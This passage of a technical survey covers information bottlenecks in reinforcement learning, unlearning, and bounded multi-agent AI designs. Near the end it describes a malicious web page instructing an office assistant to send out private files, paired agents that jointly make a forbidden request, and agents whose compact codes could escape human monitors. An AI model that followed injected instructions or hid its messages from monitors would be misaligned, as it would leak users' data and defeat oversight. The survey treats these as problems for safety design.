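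Goyal and colleagues trained agents in mazes with two rooms and tested them in mazes with 10 or 12. The agent saw only a 3 × 3 patch of squares around itself and had to reach a green square in the most distant room. With 10 small rooms, the InfoBot agent succeeded almost every time, while an ordinary agent that also received the goal solved fewer than half of the mazes. The InfoBot agent had learned to follow walls, which works in a maze of any length.

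An ablation, in which they set λ to zero and kept the same network, separates the effect of the penalty from that of the architecture. They ran it on a different task, with nine rooms in a three-by-three arrangement and an object in one of the outer rooms. They trained on small rooms and tested on larger ones:

| Agent | Success in medium rooms | Success in large rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with the goal as input | 56% | 36% |
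| InfoBot's network with λ = 0 | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

Without the penalty, InfoBot's network did worse than the ordinary agent, so the penalty must account for the whole improvement on this task. The agent had learned to head straight from doorway to doorway, since it could see a whole room from the door.

This limit is narrow because the decoder still receives the entire state. The agent can respond to any detail of its surroundings, including misleading ones, without using any information about the goal. The experiments show that habits shared between goals carry over to larger mazes of the same type.

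Goyal and colleagues also used the KL divergence as a reward rather than a penalty. They froze the trained encoder and gave a new agent a bonus for visiting states where the divergence was high, which shrank on repeated visits. Decision states are good places to explore from because paths to different goals separate there. In mazes with three rooms, this agent succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent rewarded for visiting unfamiliar states. With five rooms, it succeeded 85% of the time, while the agent rewarded for visiting unfamiliar states never succeeded. The best alternative in those mazes, an agent rewarded for encountering surprises, succeeded 54% of the time.

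### Limiting information over a sequence

Successive camera images have most of their content in common. A penalty on each observation separately counts the same information again and again. Eysenbach and colleagues instead limit the information between the whole sequence of states and the whole sequence of codes. Their method, robust predictable control or RPC, replaces the fixed reference distribution with a prediction m(z_{t+1}|z_t, a_t) of the next code from the current code and action. The agent maximises the modified reward

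r(s_t,a_t) + λ [log m(z_{t+1}|z_t,a_t) − log p(z_{t+1}|s_{t+1})]

The encoder's term, log p, penalizes information in the new observation, and the prediction's term, log m, removes the penalty for whatever the agent could have predicted. On average, the net penalty is λ times the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prediction.

Suppose one number in the code tracks the distance to the car ahead, and for the current image the encoder gives it a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Measured against a standard normal distribution, this takes 5.5 bits. Measured against the agent's own prediction, it takes 0.46 bits if the agent predicted a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the car ahead brakes and the agent had predicted a mean of 3 with the same standard deviation, it takes 18.5 bits. An agent penalized for these bits has a reason to avoid situations where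 its predictions are this far off.

In simulated driving, agents under a tighter limit overtook less often. In a version without overtaking, they stayed more than 30 metres behind the car ahead, and the number of bits per observation rose once the gap fell below 15 metres. A simulated walking robot took longer steps because each contact with the ground required many bits. Eysenbach and colleagues set no rule about safe distances or long strides, though they added a penalty of 50 for crashing in the overtaking task after their first agents crashed often.

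Instead of fixing λ, they chose a number of bits per observation and let training adjust λ until the agent met it. They compared methods at equal rates on six simulated tasks, two of them with images as input. The abstract gives the advantage as up to five times the reward of a standard bottleneck. On a two-legged walking task at 0.3 bits per observation, it was larger still:

| Method | Reward |
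|---|---|
| RPC | 3,562 |
| Bottleneck with a memory for past observations | 1,978 |
| Bottleneck on each observation | about 530 |
| The same, with the penalty also subtracted from the reward | about 530 |

Subtracting the penalty from the reward made hardly any difference on its own, which suggests that the improvement came from prediction. Part of the improvement, though, comes from how information is counted. The "equal rates" are equal values of the bound, and with a fixed reference the bound counts information again even when the bottleneck's previous code already contained it. Over a whole episode, the agents with a reward of 530 may therefore have used less information than their rate implies. A designer who wants good behaviour at a given setting of the limit still has reason to choose RPC, but the ratio doesn't measure how much more reward RPC earns from the same actual information.

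Because the agent learns to predict its own codes, it can also act with its eyes closed, feeding each prediction to the decoder in place of a new code. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this open-loop policy loses at most

R_max √(C/2)

compared with the policy that looks, where R_max is the largest possible total reward and C is the limit on information for the whole episode, in nats. The proof uses the fact that two policies whose sequences of events have a small KL divergence must earn similar rewards.

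The guarantee is correct but weak. It is informative only if C is below 2, which with a discount factor of 0.99 means less than 0.02 nats per step, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out. At 0.1 bits per step, a rate they used in several experiments, the formula allows a loss of nearly twice the largest possible reward, which is no restriction. Evidence for robustness at such rates therefore has to come from experiments.

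When observations were withheld at random from two simulated robots, Robust Predictable Control (RPC) kept more of its reward than agents that had learned a separate predictive model. Its advantage grew with the share of missing observations, and all the methods performed about equally well when none were missing. In another test, an adversary disturbed what a four-legged robot observed or the position of its body. When the adversary disturbed the body, agents that used three bits or more per observation ended up on their backs, while agents that used fewer stayed upright. The same robot also coped better with a heavier body and a more slippery floor when it had trained under an information limit. These changes had to be much larger than those in earlier research, because ordinary agents already handled the smaller ones.

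All these tests change the physics or damage the observations, which gives an obvious advantage to an agent that uses little of each observation. They do not measure whether the agent also ignores a misleading cue that is clear and predictable. The limit usually reduces reward on the training task, and it may also hamper exploration, because the places where an agent can learn most are often the hardest to predict.

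### Newer designs and results

Only a minority of methods for learning what to keep from an observation work by limiting information. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) sorts the field into six main classes, such as training on altered images and learning to predict extra quantities, and the information bottleneck is not one of them. Still, several researchers have extended RPC's idea of predictable behaviour.

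*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding the agent for the total correlation of its codes and actions over an episode. Total correlation is the number of bits saved by describing the whole sequence at once instead of each element separately. If a robot takes ten steps, alternating left and right, describing each step separately takes ten bits. Someone who knows the pattern needs only one bit, for the starting foot, so the total correlation is nine bits. A robot that stands still has a total correlation of zero, so the reward favours regular stepping over standing still.

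In practice, the method predicts each code and each action from everything before it, whereas RPC predicts only the next code from the latest code and action. On simulated robots, the method produced more regular gaits than RPC, was more robust to noise and changed physics, and got higher rewards on the original tasks. The comparison is reasonably fair to RPC, because You and colleagues ran its original program and also rebuilt it on the same software as their method.

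You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, drop the limit on information about the state, arguing that agents with too little of it perform poorly. They instead penalise the entropy of the agent's actions given its codes, and report better results than RPC on simulated walking and running, including with a humanoid robot. This penalty does not limit what the policy uses from its observations, because a policy that always takes the same action for the same code has no action entropy given that code, even if the action depends on every pixel. Their results suggest that regular movement can make a robot robust even without such a limit.

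A bottleneck can also arise without any penalty. The network in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) has to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions, and its architecture restricts how it can do so. Conditions vary, including whether the robot's controls are inverted. Together, the prediction task and the architecture can lead the network to learn a code that records whether the controls are inverted but drops finer variation within each case.

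Other work asks which information harms generalisation. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the gap between an agent's average reward on its training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D² I(Z;L)/n)

where n is the number of training levels, D depends on the range of possible rewards, and I(Z;L) is the information that the actor's code carries about the training levels. Bits about the current situation do no harm in this bound unless they also help to identify the level. (For imitation learning, *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) derives a bound that depends on the information a demonstrator's internal representation carries about the task.)

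Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor needs one bit of information per part to accept or reject it. The critic estimates the remaining reward, so it needs the number of parts left, which varies from level to level. In 16 video games, using separate networks for the actor and critic instead of a shared one lowered the actor's information about the level by 20% and raised the critic's by 35%. Agents with separate networks also outperformed agents with a shared network four times as large.

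The results of Garcin and colleagues favour limiting the information available to the policy but not to the critic, as in RPC, where the critic sees the full state. In the design of Igl and colleagues, the critic reads the same limited code as the actor, so the code has to keep information that only the critic needs.

### What the number of bits measures

When researchers report that a policy uses 0.3 bits per observation, the figure is usually the variational bound, and the same policy can have many different bounds. The car whose code has a mean of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a bound of 1.18 bits, though its code carries only 0.91. If we multiply all its codes by ten and let the decoder divide by ten, the car behaves exactly as before and its code still carries 0.91 bits, but the bound rises to 87 bits because the codes now lie far from the reference distribution. Training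 would shrink the codes again to reduce the penalty, but even at the best scale the bound is 1.16 bits, still above 0.91. Two networks with the same bound may therefore use different amounts of information, and one network may use less than another despite having a higher bound.

The figure also depends on the noise. When the noise is already small, halving it adds about one bit for each number in the code. With no noise at all the bound is infinite, and so, in general, is the mutual information itself. If the input varies continuously and the code is an exact function of it, the code carries unlimited detail about the input, one decimal place after another. Multiplying the input by 0.001 squeezes it into a thousandth of its range but removes nothing. For ordinary noiseless networks, then, mutual information cannot distinguish one that uses the whole image from one that uses the brightness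 of a single pixel, since it is infinite for both. (It stays finite if the code can take only a limited number of values.)

Computers store numbers with finite precision, which makes the mutual information between an image and its code finite but not more useful. If a noiseless encoder gives each of 1,024 equally likely images a different code, the mutual information is exactly 10 bits, no matter how similar the codes are or how little of them the decoder uses.

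Designers have to add noise to get a meaningful measure of the information a policy uses, and the result depends partly on the noise they choose. In RPC, Eysenbach and colleagues keep every standard deviation above 0.1 and every mean between −30 and 30, so each number in the code can carry about 7 bits at most, with or without an information penalty. An ordinary policy without such noise has no comparable number of bits, so we can compare its reward with RPC's but can't say how many times more information it uses.

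Selective noise injection makes the figure even harder to interpret. Igl and colleagues compute the penalty for noisy codes, but their agent plays with the noise switched off, so its decoder can respond to differences that the noise would have hidden. They note that if the noise is also off for every policy update, the penalty only keeps the numbers in the code small. The limit then affects what the network learns but does not cap the information it uses when it plays.

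Information about a variable with a limited number of values is easier to interpret, because it is finite even in a noiseless network. An agent with four possible actions, for example, has a policy complexity of at most 2 bits. The number of training levels is also limited, and Garcin and colleagues estimated how much information their trained networks carried about a level's identity by checking which codes lie close together. Such estimates can be wrong. A code computed from an image cannot contain more information about the level than the image does, but the estimate for the image was sometimes too low, so they had to cap the ratio of the code's information to the image's at 1. A low estimate for a camera image may therefore mean only that the method missed some of the information.

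## Using, learning and storing information: three different limits

Even an exact count of the bits a policy uses does not settle how much the agent knows. In a country where everyone drives on the left, a driver keeps left on every road, so this choice has a policy complexity of zero. Yet the driver had to learn one bit about the country and still remembers it. A limit on what a policy knows could apply to any of three quantities:

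- The information an agent uses is the number of bits its actions carry about the present situation, which is the policy complexity I(S;A).
- The information it acquires is the number of bits it has to find out about its environment to learn how to act.
- The information it stores is whatever its memory or its network's weights contain, whether or not any action depends on it.

The penalties described so far apply to the information an agent uses.

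### Choosing something easier to learn

Suppose a town has sixteen restaurants, two on each street. The best is worth 1 per visit, the other on its street is worth 0.9, and the other fourteen are worth nothing. A newcomer who doesn't know which is which has to acquire 4 bits to identify the best one. Finding the right street and always going to the first restaurant there takes 3 bits and earns 0.95 on average. If the penalty per bit is above 0.05, the newcomer does better to find only the street than to identify the best restaurant.

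Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, review a theory of such choices. The agent does not know its environment E, but it assigns a probability to each possible one and updates these probabilities after every reward. At time t it chooses δ(a|e), the probability of taking action a if the environment is e, to maximise

E[U(E,A)] − λ I_t(E;A)

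where U is the reward an action would bring on average in a given environment, and I_t is the mutual information under the agent's current beliefs. The unknown environment takes the place of the visible situation, so the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm solves this problem too. To act, the agent draws many possible environments from its beliefs, runs the algorithm on them, picks one of them at random and follows the rule for that one.

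When λ is zero, this is Thompson sampling, a 1933 method in which the agent picks a possible environment at random and takes the action that would be best there. The agent keeps trying any action that might be the best, which is hopeless when there are a billion such actions. When λ is positive, the agent aims for a different action, called its learning target. *Exploration Unbound* (2024) describes a target as easier to learn if it requires no more information about the environment than the best action does.

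Arumugam and colleagues prove a limit on the agent's regret, the total reward it misses by not always taking the best action. With |A| actions, T rounds and average rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most

√(½ |A| T R) + T √D

where R is the information the target requires at the start, in nats, and D is the average squared shortfall of the target compared with the best action. Take 1,000 equally promising actions and 10,000 rounds. Learning the best action requires 6.9 nats, and the limit is 5,877. For a target that requires 3 nats and has a √D of 0.05, it is 4,373. But the second term grows in proportion to T, and after about 160,000 rounds the guarantee for the best action is the better one. An easy target therefore suits an agent with little time. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) avoids the choice by giving the agent a sequence of targets,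 starting with a simple one that supports modest reward and moving on to richer ones.

In simulations with ten actions, agents with a high penalty on information kept losing reward at a steady rate. Agents with an intermediate penalty settled on the best action faster than Thompson sampling. This is possible if the shortfall in reward they tolerate is smaller than the gap between the best action and the second-best.

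In another simulation, the agent believed that three actions were worth about −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Below a λ of 0.1 it behaved like Thompson sampling, and as λ rose further it eventually chose only the most promising action. Above 10 its choices spread out again until all three actions were equally likely, which Arumugam and colleagues attributed to the penalty on information being too high for the agent to exploit it. But equal probabilities cannot be optimal, because always taking the most promising action carries no information about E and so has no penalty. It also earns 1 on average, while choosing at random earns 0. The choices probably spread out because the simulation stopped the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm too early. The algorithm starts from equal probabilities, and at a λ of 10,000 it needs about 7,000 rounds to double the odds of the best action against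 the second best.

The penalty on acquired information shrinks as the agent learns. Once the newcomer is certain which restaurant is best, I_t(E;A) is zero on every later visit. Policy complexity doesn't shrink like this, because even a driver with decades of experience has to look at the road. The penalty on acquired information also doesn't limit what the agent picks up along the way. Arumugam and colleagues assume that the agent updates its beliefs perfectly on everything it observes, including details that its target doesn't require.

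### What a policy reveals and what the weights contain

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, and an observer who at first regards all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which of the mⁿ deterministic policies earns the most reward. Swapping the action labels in some states turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best. Since ties have probability zero, each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of the original set, which gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information. The result holds for any reward that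 depends only on the state and is not the same in every state.

With 1,000 states and two actions, the optimal policy reveals 1,000 bits about the environment to an observer but uses at most one bit per decision. If the first action is best in every state, the policy uses no bits and its complexity is zero, but the observer has still learned 1,000 facts, one for each state.

The figure depends on how much the observer doesn't know at the start. In a world with regularities, one bit about which side to drive on covers thousands of roads. The proof also requires an agent that is exactly optimal, sees the whole state and never randomises, which excludes most information-limited policies. If the penalty on using information is so large that the agent takes the same action everywhere, only m policies remain, one for each action, and the agent's choice among them reveals at most log₂ m bits. A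 strong enough limit on information use can therefore reduce how much an agent's behaviour reveals.

Penalizing the information a policy uses need not reduce the information its weights contain. For example, a network could work out the answer to a question but have a final weight of zero that blocks the answer from reaching the output. The mutual information between states and actions, I(S;A), depends only on the probabilities of the actions, so it is the same as for a network that never learned the answer. Changing that one weight brings the answer back. Training under a penalty on use may cause some forgetting as a side effect, but the objective does not reward it.

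Real systems can hold information that they fail to use. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared the knowledge three language models expressed with what a scoring method could extract from their internal signals. The scoring method found more, with an average relative gap of 40%. Arumugam and colleagues cite similar findings in animals and children. In behavioural tests, mice could tell apart patterns whose angles differed by 20 to 30 degrees, while recordings from visual areas of the mouse brain showed sensitivity to differences of 0.37 degrees. In another experiment, children aged 8 to 12 slowed down when the structure of a task changed, a sign that they had noticed, but unlike teenagers and adults, they did not make better decisions as a result.

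Removing stored information requires a different objective. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) defines removal with the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after an attempt to make the model forget. The attempt succeeds completely if

I(U(θ);Y) = 0

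so that the weights would look no different, apart from chance, if the answer had been the other year. Many methods aim for less. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, separates methods meant to remove knowledge from methods that only stop a model from expressing it, by changing the prompt, the internal signals or the output. Suppression is the more practical option, because true removal often means modifying every parameter and is hard to guarantee. It can still do damage. When Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, suppressed the text of particular songs and books almost completely, the models also got worse on content that nobody had asked them to forget.

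Developers can also keep the information out of the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered unwanted material out of the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with suppression during the original training, which made the knowledge substantially harder to acquire by fine-tuning than filtering alone did. Neither approach stops a model from using a document that a user pastes into the prompt, even if the model never saw that document in training.

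An agent also stores information in the memory it builds up while running. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2025) limits the mutual information between this memory and everything the agent has observed to B bits, and derives the best use of those bits for a simple prediction problem. Suppose the agent observes two independent quantities with variances of 16 and 1. With one bit of memory, it should use the whole bit for the first. With three bits, it should use 2.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. A quantity that varies little may therefore get no memory, even if a mistake about it would be very harmful, unless the designer gives its errors more weight.

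### A different response once in a thousand decisions

Policy complexity is an average over situations, and an average says little about rare ones. Suppose an agent takes its normal action except in one situation, which makes up a thousandth of its decisions and in which it always does something else. Its policy complexity is

0.001 log₂ 1000 + 0.999 log₂ (1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits

Even a cap of a tenth of a bit per decision leaves ample room for this exception.

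A penalty on each bit is harder to get around than a cap with room to spare. Let g be the extra reward for deviating in the rare situation and c the loss from deviating anywhere else. By the same reasoning as for the car that rarely meets a pedestrian, never deviating is the best policy only if

0.001 exp(g/λ) + 0.999 exp(−c/λ) ≤ 1

If deviating elsewhere is very costly, the second term vanishes, and the exception begins to pay once

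g > λ ln 1000 ≈ 6.9λ

with λ as the price per nat. Cheaper mistakes lower the hurdle, to 6.4λ when c equals λ and to 4.6λ when c is a tenth of λ. Just above the hurdle, the agent deviates only occasionally. With very costly mistakes elsewhere, it deviates in 9% of the rare situations when g is 7λ, in 66% at 8λ and in 95% at 10λ.

Rarity raises the hurdle slowly:

| The situation occurs once in | Bits per decision if the agent always deviates there | Gain at which deviating begins to pay |
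|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 6.9λ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 13.8λ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00000003 | 20.7λ |

An exception that comes up a thousand times less often brings in a thousand times less reward on average, but its average penalty falls almost as fast. What remains is the logarithm. At the λ of 10⁻⁴ that worked best for Igl and colleagues in Coinrun, a response to a one-in-a-billion situation would have to gain only about 0.002 units of reward. (Their penalty applies to the variational bound, so the actual hurdle may be higher.)

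Any positive penalty on information is enough to remove an exception that doesn't increase reward in training. But if the situation where the exception applies never occurs in training, it contributes neither reward nor penalty, so the objective doesn't restrict what the agent does there.

### Limits on the worst case

A designer could instead limit the divergence from the default in each situation separately. An agent that always deviates in the one-in-a-thousand situation diverges from its default by 10 bits there. If the limit is one bit per situation, and the agent never deviates elsewhere, it can deviate in the rare situation only about 12% of the time.

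But the same limit would make a car brake for only 12% of pedestrians if it met one every thousand decisions and never braked for anything else. The divergence measures how unusual a response is, and the right response to an emergency is usually unusual. To permit braking while forbidding some other rare action, the designer would have to set the default by hand, which requires knowing beforehand which rare actions are good.

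A hard cap on message size does not have this effect. A wire that carries one bit per decision can transmit "normal" 999 times and "exception" once. Wen and colleagues describe their limit as a relaxation of a hard cap on memory, which is more realistic but difficult to handle mathematically. They note that at large scale the two limits nearly agree on how much the memory can hold. Both limits leave room for a rare exception.

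*On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that learn a simplified model of their environment. The model's error is the square of its largest mistake about the long-run value of any action in any state, so a rare state counts as much as a common one. This worst-case measure protects information about rare dangers, which a model judged on its average error might discard, but it doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a rare opportunity that its designers would rather it ignored.

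### Components that receive restricted information

Withholding information is a firmer limit than any penalty. An agent that has never received a customer's address, in training or in use, cannot pass it on, even in rare situations. The position paper *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia, Pedro Ortega and colleagues, proposes building AI systems out of components restricted in this way. Each component has a narrow task and gets only the data, tools and permissions it needs, and people or other programs monitor the messages between components.

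Their example is an office assistant built as a single agent that can read private files, read untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders. This is a serious security risk, since a malicious page could contain instructions to send the files out. Under the proposal, one component might summarise web pages without access to the files, while another works with the files but cannot contact anyone outside. Developers could then check each component against a short list of what it may receive and do, and trace a failure to the component that caused it. The restrictions Hyland and colleagues have in mind also include penalties on policy complexity, limits on memory, and unlearning.

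The main objection is that components that are safe alone can be unsafe together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two agents that are each safe on every input when they run alone. One never requests an action, and the other stops. Once they can exchange messages, the pair makes a forbidden request. In the office assistant, the web component might copy a malicious instruction into its summary, and the component with file access might follow it. Hyland and colleagues accept that testing components separately is not enough, and also rely on monitoring the messages.

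Monitoring works only if the messages are readable. Hyland and colleagues list as an open problem that agents with a tight communication budget may develop compact codes that people cannot read. Limiting the information in each message is meant to contain the agents, but it could make them harder to oversee. Using several monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. If three monitors each miss one harmful message in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss one in a thousand, whereas three copies of the same model may all miss the same one in ten.

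Some component also has to divide up the work, and if it has all the information and directs every other component, the system again depends on a single powerful agent. Hyland and colleagues suggest using several coordinators, each with a narrow role, that check one another and refer critical decisions to people. This adds overhead, and they concede that a single agent may do better on tasks that require a unified context or a long chain of dependent steps. They also concede that some useful tasks require planning or persuasion, and that no restriction can cleanly separate the useful uses of these abilities from the harmful ones.

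They leave open whether developers should build limited components from scratch or start from a general model and constrain it. Giving copies of one general model different permissions would be easier. Each copy would receive little information about the task as a whole, but its weights would still contain everything the general model had learned.

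## Which spurious features a limit removes and which it keeps

An information limit stops a policy from using a part of its input if using that part takes bits and does not increase reward in training. Irrelevant details, such as the shape of the clouds, always meet this condition.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, prove a general version of this for classifiers. They call a variable n a nuisance if it affects the input x but is independent of the label y. If a code z keeps all the information that x contains about y, then

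I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y)

Suppose an image contains one bit about the right action. A code of three bits can then hold at most two bits about any nuisance, and a code of one bit can hold none. The theorem does not cover spurious features, because they are not independent of the label in training. (If a detail matches the right action by chance in a small training set, the penalty removes it only if it exceeds the reward the detail adds there.)

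### Two cues that compete

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, each of which is right half the time, and earns 1 for the right one and 0 otherwise. It sees two cues that each point to one of the actions. In training, the core cue is right 90% of the time and the spurious cue 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. After training, the spurious cue becomes random, while the core cue is still right 90% of the time.

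| Policy | Reward in training | Bits | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the core cue | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Copy the spurious cue | 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ignore both | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Copying either cue takes exactly one bit, so no value of λ makes copying the core cue score higher than copying the spurious one. Combining the cues earns no more reward than following the spurious cue alone, because the cues disagree in 14% of decisions and the spurious cue is right in 68% of those. When the penalty on information is small, the best policy therefore ignores the core cue.

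As λ increases, the policy becomes more random, especially where the cues disagree, because a mistake there loses less reward on average. With λ at 0.4 per nat, the best policy follows the cues 92% of the time when they agree and the spurious cue 71% of the time when they disagree, so the core cue has only a little influence. After the change, the agent is right 58% of the time, and no other λ gets it above 59%. Its reward in training has fallen from 0.95 to 0.87.

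There is slightly more reason to keep the core cue if an information bottleneck preserves information about the right action instead of reward. Both cues together give 0.83 bits about the right action, compared with 0.71 for the spurious cue alone. Encoding both takes 0.58 more bits than encoding one, so keeping both is better than keeping only the spurious cue if λ is below about 0.2. But the core cue then affects only how confident the network is. The network still follows the spurious cue whenever the two conflict, and it is right half the time after the change.

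With the figures reversed, the limit helps the designer. Copying the core cue now earns 0.95 both in training and afterwards, and the weaker spurious cue adds nothing. An agent that had learned perfectly would ignore the spurious cue even without a limit, so the limit matters for imperfectly trained networks that still encode it.

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) analyse such a case in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Both cues are 0 or 1 in training, and the core cue is always right. A classifier gives each cue a weight and predicts 1 when the weighted sum is more than half the total weight. It makes no mistakes in training as long as the core cue has the larger weight. With weights of 1 for the core cue and 0.5 for the spurious cue, for example, the threshold is 0.75. But if the spurious cue later takes the value 2 when the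 core cue is 0, the sum is 1 and the classifier wrongly predicts 1. An information bottleneck avoids this error by selecting the core cue alone. If the cues agree 90% of the time in training, using both takes 1.47 bits, while using only the core cue takes 1 bit.

Ordinary training also reduces the weight on the spurious cue in this example, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that when training with a bottleneck has reduced the spurious weight to 0.1% of the core weight, ordinary training has only reduced it to 9% or more.

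In the remaining case, the two cues always agree in training. Copying either one earns a reward of 1 and takes one bit. After the change, one policy is always right and the other is right half the time. A penalty on bits, whatever its size, favors neither policy, so the cue the agent uses depends on how its network learns.

### Simplicity bias

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn whatever is easiest to compute, which is called simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so a network could sort the images by either half. Every network sorted them by the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference to the result. Larger networks, regularisation,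 training on deliberately disturbed images and averaging several networks did not change this.

The networks may still have stored some information from the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* finds that such networks do respond to the vehicles when only their strongest components are kept. This would be another case of a network storing information it does not use.

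A network can favor a simple cue over a more reliable one. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study inputs made of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. The third number agrees with the label in all but a small share of examples. The XOR rule is always right, but a network has to combine the first two numbers to use it, because neither predicts the label alone.

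LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the shortcut, the third number, first and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, those examples no longer change its weights, and it stops making progress on the XOR rule. At the end of training, it is right on almost all examples where the shortcut works and wrong on almost all where it fails. This happens even with enough data to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

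The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. If the share stays constant, the paper's preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns XOR without forgetting the shortcut, and that its units split into one group for each.

The XOR rule and the shortcut each use one bit, but only the XOR rule is always right, so it scores higher on reward minus λ times bits whenever λ is small enough to make using the input worthwhile. The network ends up with the shortcut because of the order in which it learns, which is not part of the objective. An information penalty would not change the ranking of the two rules, and LaBonte and Muthukumar did not test whether it would change the order of learning.

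### Bits per decision and the length of a rule

The XOR rule, like the chess question with a one-bit answer, is harder than its policy complexity suggests. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted coded message, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plan no matter how hard it is to decode.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what an observer can compute. Under this definition, unlike Shannon's, processing a message can add information about its subject, because decoding it makes its contents available to an observer who could not have used the original.

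Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a rule, and it measures a part of the difficulty that policy complexity leaves out. "Brake when this pixel is red" is short, while a rule for recognising pedestrians in any clothing and any light is long. A penalty on description length therefore favours the pixel rule, whereas a penalty on policy complexity treats both rules the same if they lead to the same actions.

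Achille and Soatto apply a related penalty to the information a network's weights contain about its training data. The information needed to memorise random labels grows in proportion to the number of examples. With real labels, it levels off because one rule covers many examples. Limiting this information stopped a large image classifier from memorising random labels, with a sharp transition at the point the theory predicted.

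### How the amount of data changes the preferred cue

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict which cue a network will rely on. They treat learning as a problem of sending a message. The receiver has N inputs and needs their labels. The sender first transmits a rule and then, for each input, whatever the receiver still needs to find the label. This is called a two-part code, and its expected length is

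L(rule) + N × (average number of bits per label that the rule leaves open)

The best rule minimizes the total number of bits needed to write down the rule and then the labels given the rule. Suppose a simple rule takes 20 bits and is right 75% of the time, so each label takes another 0.81 bits. A second rule takes 2,000 bits and is always right, so the labels need no extra bits. For 1,000 examples, the totals are 831 and 2,000 bits, so the simple rule is better. For 10,000 examples, they are 8,133 and 2,000 bits. The second rule becomes better at about 2,440 examples.

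With N examples, each bit of the rule adds 1/N to the average loss per example, so the penalty on a long rule shrinks as data accumulate. The rest of the theory instead penalizes the bits used per decision, and that penalty stays the same however much data there is.

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues built a task from images of handwritten digits, 32 pixels on a side. The network has to say whether the digit is at least 5. Each image can carry three cues:

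- The shape of the digit determines the label, apart from a share of labels that the designers flip at random.
- The digit is red or green. In one environment red means "at least 5", and in the other environment green does.
- A watermark in the last column of pixels is one of several random patterns, and each environment has its own set.

In one scenario, the images have no watermarks, no labels are flipped, and three quarters of the images come from one environment. Colour alone gives the right label 75% of the time, and shape gives it every time. The theory predicts that a network will use colour when it is trained on few examples and shape when it is trained on many.

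The other scenario has equal numbers of images from both environments, so colour alone doesn't help predict the label. Shape is only 85% accurate because 15% of the labels are flipped. But each environment has its own 50 watermarks, and a network that memorises all 100 can tell which environment an image comes from, interpret its colour accordingly and always be right. The theory predicts that a network will rely on shape when it has a moderate amount of data, and on watermarks and colour when it has a large amount. Using watermarks and colour gives the highest accuracy in training but fails in a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks.

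Nobody can compute the shortest description of a rule, so Marty and colleagues estimated its length from how quickly networks learn the rule. For each cue, they shuffled all the other cues so that a network could learn only that one, and trained new networks on increasingly large sets of examples. They then added up how much each network's loss on the next batch of examples exceeded the final network's loss. On a graph of loss against the number of examples, this sum is the area between the curve and its final level. By this measure, a rule is short if a network learns it from few examples.

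Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the same area to estimate roughly how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They stress that learning a lot of structure does not guarantee success on a new task.

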